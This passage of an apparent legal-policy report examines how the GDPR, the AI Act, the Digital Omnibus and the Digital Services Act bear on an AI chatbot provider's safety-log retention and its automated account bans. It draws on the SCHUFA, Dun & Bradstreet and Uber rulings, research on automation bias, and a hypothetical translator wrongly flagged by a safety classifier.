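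The Dublin company is in the SRB's position because it can connect the codes to its users whenever it wants to ban someone, so all of the GDPR still applies to its log. Pseudonyms would lower the risk if a thief copied the log, which would help the company at the balancing step. They would also make it easier to share data with an outside laboratory that studies attacks. The laboratory might be outside the GDPR if it could not identify anyone, but people often give their names, employers and addresses in chats, so removing account names would rarely be enough.

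| Change to the log | What becomes easier to justify | What the change leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Delete text after 14 days and keep labels until day 30 | Necessity and data minimisation | A label such as "self-harm" is itself sensitive |
| Replace account names with codes | The balance between safety and privacy | The company can still identify users |
| Keep business customers' chats in their own storage | The company's own storage of text | Employees' rights against their employer, and any alerts the company receives |

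Moving the log to the customer also moves many of the legal duties. If the law firm keeps its lawyers' chats in its own cloud account, the firm must decide when to delete them, including whether keeping them for 30 days is necessary, and must answer any lawyer who asks for a copy. The AI company might then be only a processor when its software analyses the log. If it used the resulting alerts to decide whether to suspend the firm's account, it would probably be a controller for the alerts.

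### Why a government could not simply order the same log

The Court has repeatedly rejected laws that required telephone and internet companies to keep records about all their customers. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that required companies to keep, for six months to two years, records of who contacted whom, when and from where. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled that countries could not require the general and indiscriminate retention of such records to fight crime.

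A later German law set shorter periods, requiring companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten, but the Court still rejected it in *SpaceNet* (2022). The four-week period was slightly shorter than the Dublin company's 30 days, and the law did not cover what people said. A law that required chatbot companies to keep the full text of every conversation would be more intrusive.

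These judgments do allow some retention. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court accepted that a government facing a genuine and serious threat to national security could order general retention for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body. To fight serious crime, a government may order companies to keep IP addresses, keep other records about particular groups or places, or quickly preserve data they already hold. In the same judgment, the Court applied the ban on indiscriminate retention to companies that host online content as well as telephone companies.

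The rulings limit what governments may compel, so they do not bind the Dublin company in the same way. Most of them interpret a law on the confidentiality of electronic communications, which may not cover a conversation between a person and a machine. The company's voluntary log has to pass the ordinary GDPR tests instead. *SpaceNet* therefore does not prove that a 30-day log is illegal, but the judgments still matter because the same rights to privacy and data protection influence how courts apply the GDPR. The judgments would also limit any European version of the record-keeping duty that American banks have. Such a law might be allowed to require companies to keep flagged chats about biological weapons, but probably not everyone's chats in case the police later needed them.

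### Logs that the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to automatically log events that help people notice risks and monitor how the systems work. High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose job applicants, and some used in education, policing and access to public services. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, require something different.

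These duties do not apply yet. EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules this year, and *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement took effect in July, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk, so the Dublin company could not use these rules to justify its log. But an employer that used the chatbot to rank job applicants would have a legal obligation to keep certain logs, and an applicant could not object to that storage as they could to storage based on legitimate interests. This duty covers records of events, which need not include every word of a conversation. A log could record when the system ranked the applicants, which version of the model it used and which manager accepted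 the result. An employer that kept complete transcripts for six months would still have to explain why it needed them.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to document serious incidents and report them to the authorities. They need some records of what happened to investigate an incident, and this need supports keeping confirmed cases for longer than ordinary chats.

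The GDPR can require monitoring despite its data-minimisation rules. In *Russmedia* (2025), a Romanian website published a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The Court ruled that the site's operator had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check that the person placing them was entitled to publish that data.

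### What regulators have done to chatbot companies

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has been the most active European regulator of chatbots. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned a month later, after OpenAI gave users more information and a way to object to training, and added an age check. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, mainly for training its models without an adequate legal basis, telling people too little and failing to verify ages. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

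The Garante also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age check. In January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it.

None of these cases was decided on how long a company may keep a safety log, so the Dublin company can draw only limited lessons from them. A company that cannot name its legal basis or denies that the GDPR applies risks trouble with regulators before anyone asks about retention periods. The complaints about age checks also show that regulators sometimes want companies to find out more about their users. A chatbot company that collects no information about its users' ages holds less data, but it cannot give children the protection that the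 same regulators expect.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. A new Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The proposal has changed direction several times since:

- In February, the EU's data protection authorities advised that the rule was unnecessary, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.
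- In April, the member states rejected it. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* turned out to be premature.
- In May, a new compromise text moved much of the rule's substance into a recital, which helps courts to interpret a law but is not itself binding.
- On 21 October, the member states brought the rule back as Article 88bis when they adopted their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

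Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides will negotiate. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Their political groups still disagreed widely in October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The Dublin company therefore has to follow the current GDPR for now.

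Article 88bis might cover the company's log, because scanning chats with a classifier is arguably part of operating an AI system. noyb (2026), the privacy group that Schrems founded, warns that the rule would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen reads it more narrowly and thinks the company would still have to weigh its interests against those of its users. That reading better fits the rule's reference to the existing legal basis. The rule would make the first step of the test easier, but the company already passes that step and would still have to prove that it needs 30 days.

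The Commission's original version included an unconditional right to object. That would suit someone who does not want a company to train a model on their posts. If it had also applied to safety monitoring, it could have made that monitoring ineffective, because an attacker could have opted out of being logged. The member states' version instead uses the ordinary right to object, which lets the company refuse when it has compelling grounds.

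A separate exception for sensitive data would be of limited help to the company. Under the member states' position, such data could be in AI training sets only by accident, and a company that found it would normally have to delete it. Barczentewicz notes that the May draft expressly excluded data from users' prompts. The exception's drafters had in mind models trained on web pages, not safety logs full of private conversations.

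The member states would also add an article on pseudonyms. Like *EDPS v SRB*, it would treat coded data as outside the GDPR for a recipient that cannot identify anyone, but Cornelißen reports that processors would always remain covered. An AI company that analysed a law firm's log on the firm's behalf would therefore be covered even if it saw only codes. In its comments in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), Germany wanted the principle in the GDPR's articles rather than a recital.

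Other changes could make it harder for users to find out what a log contains. An early draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), described overly broad access requests as excessive, which would let a company refuse them or charge a fee. Users who don't know what the company has recorded would struggle to make a precise request. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute expect the package to weaken workers' data rights, and that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend theirs. Employees whose chats appear in an employer's log may need to do the same.

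### Whether the GDPR is too strict or too loose

Some critics think the GDPR discourages useful work because companies cannot predict how regulators will apply it. ICLE, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, complained in comments on the Omnibus that the law has become harder to apply and its enforcement less predictable. Article 9 supports this point, though ICLE was not writing about safety logs. A cautious company might delete chats immediately rather than risk a fine, and then miss an attack that a two-week record would have revealed. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to assess the risk of a fine than small ones can.

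Barczentewicz also discusses separate EU rules under which a website generally needs consent before it reads information from a visitor's device. The May draft of the Omnibus made a security exception, but only for the security of the "interface". Peter Craddock, a lawyer Barczentewicz quotes, pointed out that fraudsters would often have to consent before a company could act against them. A chatbot company that wants to recognise a banned user's laptop could face the same problem. The October text appears to have improved this, since Cornelißen lists the security of the service itself among the exceptions.

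Other critics think the exceptions are already too generous. The Dublin company carries out the legitimate-interests test itself, usually in private, and logging may continue for years before a regulator reviews the test. Words such as "safety" and "security" can cover both a bomb threat and an unpaid subscription. noyb argues that the safeguards in Article 88bis add nothing, because the duties it refers to would apply anyway. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the digital-rights network EDRi, called for the whole package to be rejected.

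Both complaints have some basis, because a vague rule can deter a cautious company while leaving a less cautious one wide discretion. Regulators could do more about both by publishing guidance specifically on safety logs than by adding exceptions, which would address only the first complaint, or prohibitions, which would address only the second. They could accept a short default retention period, such as 14 or 30 days, for companies that limit human review, require evidence to justify keeping logs longer, and explain what a company should do when it finds sensitive chats that haven't been flagged.

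## Automated decisions: the SCHUFA judgment and AI account bans

European law limits the decisions a company may make about someone using software alone. Suppose a freelance translator uses the Dublin company's chatbot to translate a thriller about a poisoning. The safety classifier flags her account, a reviewer clicks "confirm" after eight seconds, and the company bans her. Article 22 of the GDPR probably forbids this if she depends on the chatbot for her living, because nobody can assess a case like hers in eight seconds. The leading cases concern a loan, a phone contract and ride-hailing drivers, but much of their reasoning also applies to account bans.

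### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person made without meaningful human involvement. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice usually known as SCHUFA, sets out three conditions. Article 22 applies only if all three hold:

1. There is a decision, which can be any measure that affects the person.
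2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly".

The GDPR's examples of automated decisions are recruitment without any human involvement and software that refuses an online loan application. The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the person affected never objects.

There are three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must still be able to reach a human, give their side and contest the result. If the decision uses sensitive data, the company also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The GDPR's recitals add that such decisions should not concern children.

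None of these exceptions easily fits an automatic ban. A user who accepts long terms of service has hardly given explicit consent to being banned by software. Under the recitals, a law might allow automated decisions to protect the security of a service, but the Dublin company would have to find such a law. Its best argument is that it cannot serve millions of customers safely unless software stops attackers at once. That could justify pausing an account immediately, but a permanent ban can usually wait until someone has read the chat.

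### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

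The Court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the lender generally would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score.

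This reasoning matters for safety monitoring when one organisation raises an alarm and another acts on it. Suppose an AI provider sends employers alerts about their staff, and employers dismiss the person in 98 of every 100 "high severity" cases. The alert itself is then probably a decision, and the provider can't avoid Article 22 by pointing out that it dismissed nobody. The Court did not set a percentage, but the argument would be much weaker if employers investigated each alert and dismissed only 30 in 100.

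A report to the police is less likely to meet this test, because officers normally make their own inquiries. But if they searched the home of almost everyone a provider's software reported, the software's report would in effect be the decision to search.

### What explanation a person is owed

In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her even suggested that her credit was good.

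In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a court-appointed expert thought a woman who had been scored should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The judges preferred an explanation she could use. A company must describe, in clear language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

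Telling the translator only that she "violated our usage policies" would therefore be too vague, and a file of the classifier's parameters would be useless to her. The company could instead tell her that the software reacted to 14 messages about untraceable poisons, did not take into account the manuscript she had uploaded, and would not have flagged her without those messages. She could then reply that all 14 came from chapter nine of the manuscript.

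The same explanation could teach a real poisoner which messages to avoid. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access because a trade secret is involved. This procedure would suit safety classifiers well, because a regulator could examine the exact thresholds in confidence while the translator learned which of her messages had counted against her.

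### The drivers whom Uber and Ola had to answer

The fullest rulings on human review come from Amsterdam and concern four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its software only raised a suspicion, and two members of its risk team then examined the facts. In 2021 the district court accepted this as meaningful human involvement because both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* explains.

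The appeals court overturned that finding for three of the drivers in April 2023. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber could not show how its employees had influenced the result. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

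The number of reviewers therefore matters less than what they do. Guidelines from European regulators require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. After the Uber ruling, a company also needs evidence that the reviewer used that authority, such as a note of what they read and what counted in the user's favour or, better still, a conversation with the user.

In linked rulings on the same day, the court required Uber and its competitor Ola to disclose the factors behind automated decisions and roughly how much weight each carried, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch case note. Ola's drivers had asked about its "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court did not let the companies withhold everything as trade secrets, since a partial explanation would have protected those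 secrets well enough. Uber did not comply with the ruling on the closed accounts, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. If a company's reviewers are involved just enough that a decision no longer counts as solely automated, the company avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain its software, even if the decision rests mostly on the software's output. Austria's regulator had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020. The AI Act has since added a right to an explanation for decisions based on some high-risk systems, but software that bans chatbot users is not normally classed as high-risk.

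The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority, announced in August that its Dutch counterpart had fined Uber €824.99 million over automated driver suspensions. The Dutch authority considered even temporary suspensions significant because drivers could not earn money during them. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the case covers 2018 to 2022 and that Uber will appeal. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent ones, and that only 126 European drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That is a reasonable argument for a smaller fine, but the loss of income was just as serious for those 126 people.

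### Which bans are serious enough

Losing a chatbot account is usually less serious than losing a job, so Article 22 will not cover every ban. The likely results below extend the reasoning in the Uber cases, but a court could decide differently.

| Action by the provider | "Similarly significant" effect? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking one reply or sending a warning | No | The user can carry on |
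| Suspending a hobbyist for a day | Probably not | The inconvenience soon passes |
| Banning someone with years of saved chats | Unclear | It depends on whether they can retrieve the chats |
| Banning a translator who works with the chatbot | Probably | She may lose income and clients |
| Reporting someone to the police | Usually | Officers may question them or search their home |

The translator could switch to another company's chatbot, which weakens her case. Her case would be much stronger if providers shared their lists of banned users and every major service then refused her.

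The provider often cannot tell a hobbyist from someone who relies on the account for work. It could ask, but that would mean collecting more information about all its users. A simpler policy is to have a person properly review every permanent ban and let software act alone only when the effect is small or brief.

### How often reviewers follow the software

People who check a computer's advice often accept it, even when it is wrong. In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could receive. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that clerks changed the result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, although they had the power to do so. This does not prove that the clerks were careless, because nobody knows how many results were wrong.

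Experiments can settle that point, because the researchers know the right answers. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Accuracy fell from about 82% with correct suggestions to 46% with wrong ones among the most experienced radiologists, and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

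If a provider's reviewers did no better with chats than the experiment's participants did with scans, the least experienced would confirm about 80 of every 100 mistaken flags and the most experienced about 54. The real numbers could be quite different, because reading a chat is not like reading a scan, but the experiment is good evidence that expertise alone does not make someone an independent check.

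Reviewers do better when they have information that the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, probably because they had also heard the call and could see the family's records. A reviewer who sees only the translator's 14 messages about poison has no extra information of this kind, but one who can also see the manuscript would probably clear her.

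A provider can test whether its reviewers decide independently of the classifier. It could add to the review queue 100 chats that experts have already judged harmless. If reviewers confirm 60 of them as violations, the review is failing. A low rate of reversals proves little, because an accurate classifier leaves few mistakes to reverse. The provider could also hide the classifier's score until the reviewer has recorded an opinion.

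Proper review of every ban would be expensive but possible. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 come to about 63,000 a day. Spending two minutes on each would take 2,100 hours a day, or about 260 people working eight-hour shifts. Many of those bans probably concern fake accounts or users in unsupported countries, which staff could check in batches. Reviewers could then spend more than two minutes on serious cases, such as a user accused of planning a poisoning.

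### Notice and appeal

The GDPR requires a company to tell people in advance that it makes solely automated decisions, broadly how they work and what may follow from them. After a ban, the user can ask for the explanation described in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. Where an exception allows the automated decision, the user can also appeal to a person who has the power to reverse it. If no exception applies, an appeal does not make the ban lawful, because the company should not have automated the decision.

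The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, goes further for some services. A hosting service, which stores information at its users' request, must give reasons when it suspends or closes an account for breaking its rules. These must include the facts it relied on, the rule the user broke, whether software played a part, and how to challenge the decision. An online platform, which also spreads users' content to the public, must accept complaints for at least six months and may not decide them by software alone. Its users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. Small companies are exempt from the platform rules.

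It is unsettled whether a private chatbot is a hosting service. It stores users' chats, but mainly to answer users and show them their history. It is probably not an online platform, because nobody else sees the chats, though a public gallery of user-made chatbots could be one. If the hosting rules apply, they require more than OpenAI's statement that it "may" notify users of enforcement and the reasons for it. A hosting service must also tell the authorities when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, so a European provider could have much less discretion over police referrals than an American one.

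Appeals are a more useful check on the software when banned users receive a good explanation. Only about 3.5% of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 led to an appeal, so nobody can tell from its reversals how many of the other bans were mistakes. Many of the users who didn't appeal probably knew they had broken the rules, but an innocent person who receives no explanation may not appeal either.

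### Keeping evidence for an appeal

If the Dublin company deletes the translator's chats after 30 days and she appeals on day 45, nobody can check whether the ban was right. Data minimisation does not require the company to delete that evidence, because deciding an appeal fairly is a legitimate purpose for keeping it.

The company could keep the flagged exchange, the classifier's score, the software version and the reviewer's notes until the appeal deadline passes. With 500 confirmed violations a month and a six-month deadline, it would hold 3,000 cases at a time, plus any still in dispute. Only the staff who handle appeals would need access. The company could also offer the user a copy so that she would not have to rely on its records, although some material, such as instructions for a weapon, would be dangerous to hand over.

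This works for individual appeals because the company knows whose records it needs. But an audit of the whole system requires data about many people who have no dispute with the company.

### Sensitive data and tests for bias

Suppose the company wants to know whether its classifier treats Muslim users unfairly. It compares 10,000 innocent Muslim users with 10,000 innocent users who have no religion, and finds 60 false flags in the first group and 20 in the second. An innocent Muslim is three times as likely to be flagged. With only 500 people in each group, the company would have expected about three false flags in the first and one in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

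To find a rare error, the company therefore needs records of many people, including those it never flagged. It also needs data on their religion, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects. A company that keeps only its records of confirmed violations could not run this test.

Artificial messages can replace some of this data. Testers could write thousands of pairs of messages that differ in one detail, such as "mosque" in one and "church" in the other, and check whether they get different scores. This doesn't use anyone's private chats, but it finds only the kinds of bias that the testers think to look for.

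The AI Act allows suppliers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access and reuse, prevent other organisations from accessing the data, and record why they needed it. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. They can keep the totals, such as the 60 and 20 false flags, which show what the test found without identifying anyone.

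The original allowance would not normally have covered the Dublin company's classifier. The 2026 amendments that postponed the high-risk rules moved the allowance to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI built by someone else. The European Commission had wanted to replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary", but the Parliament and the member states kept the stricter test. More companies can now look for bias, under much the same safeguards. The allowance does not require them to do so, and a company that suspects its classifier is unfair may prefer not to check.

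### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would have made automated decisions easier to justify. The Council of the EU reproduced the proposed text in a February 2026 working document. One of its two main changes recast the right not to face such decisions as a list of conditions under which companies may make them. This would have changed less than it might seem, because the Court already reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions.

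The other change would have let a company automate decisions necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". At present, the translator can argue that an automatic ban was unnecessary because a person could have read her chats first. Under the proposal, she could no longer have relied on that argument. She could still have demanded human review afterwards, but by then she might have missed a deadline and lost a client.

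The Commission wanted the change to provide legal certainty, and companies have reason to complain that "necessary" is vague. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at EDRi, doubts that it would. In an article by Vorniceanu (2026), she warns that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. A chatbot provider that hired very few reviewers could then claim that its small staff made automatic bans necessary.

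In March 2026 EDRi reported that the member states' first compromise draft no longer contained the proposal to weaken Article 22. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position, and the proposal could still return, as the rule on AI and legitimate interests did. Until the two sides agree on a final text, the existing Article 22 applies to the translator's ban.
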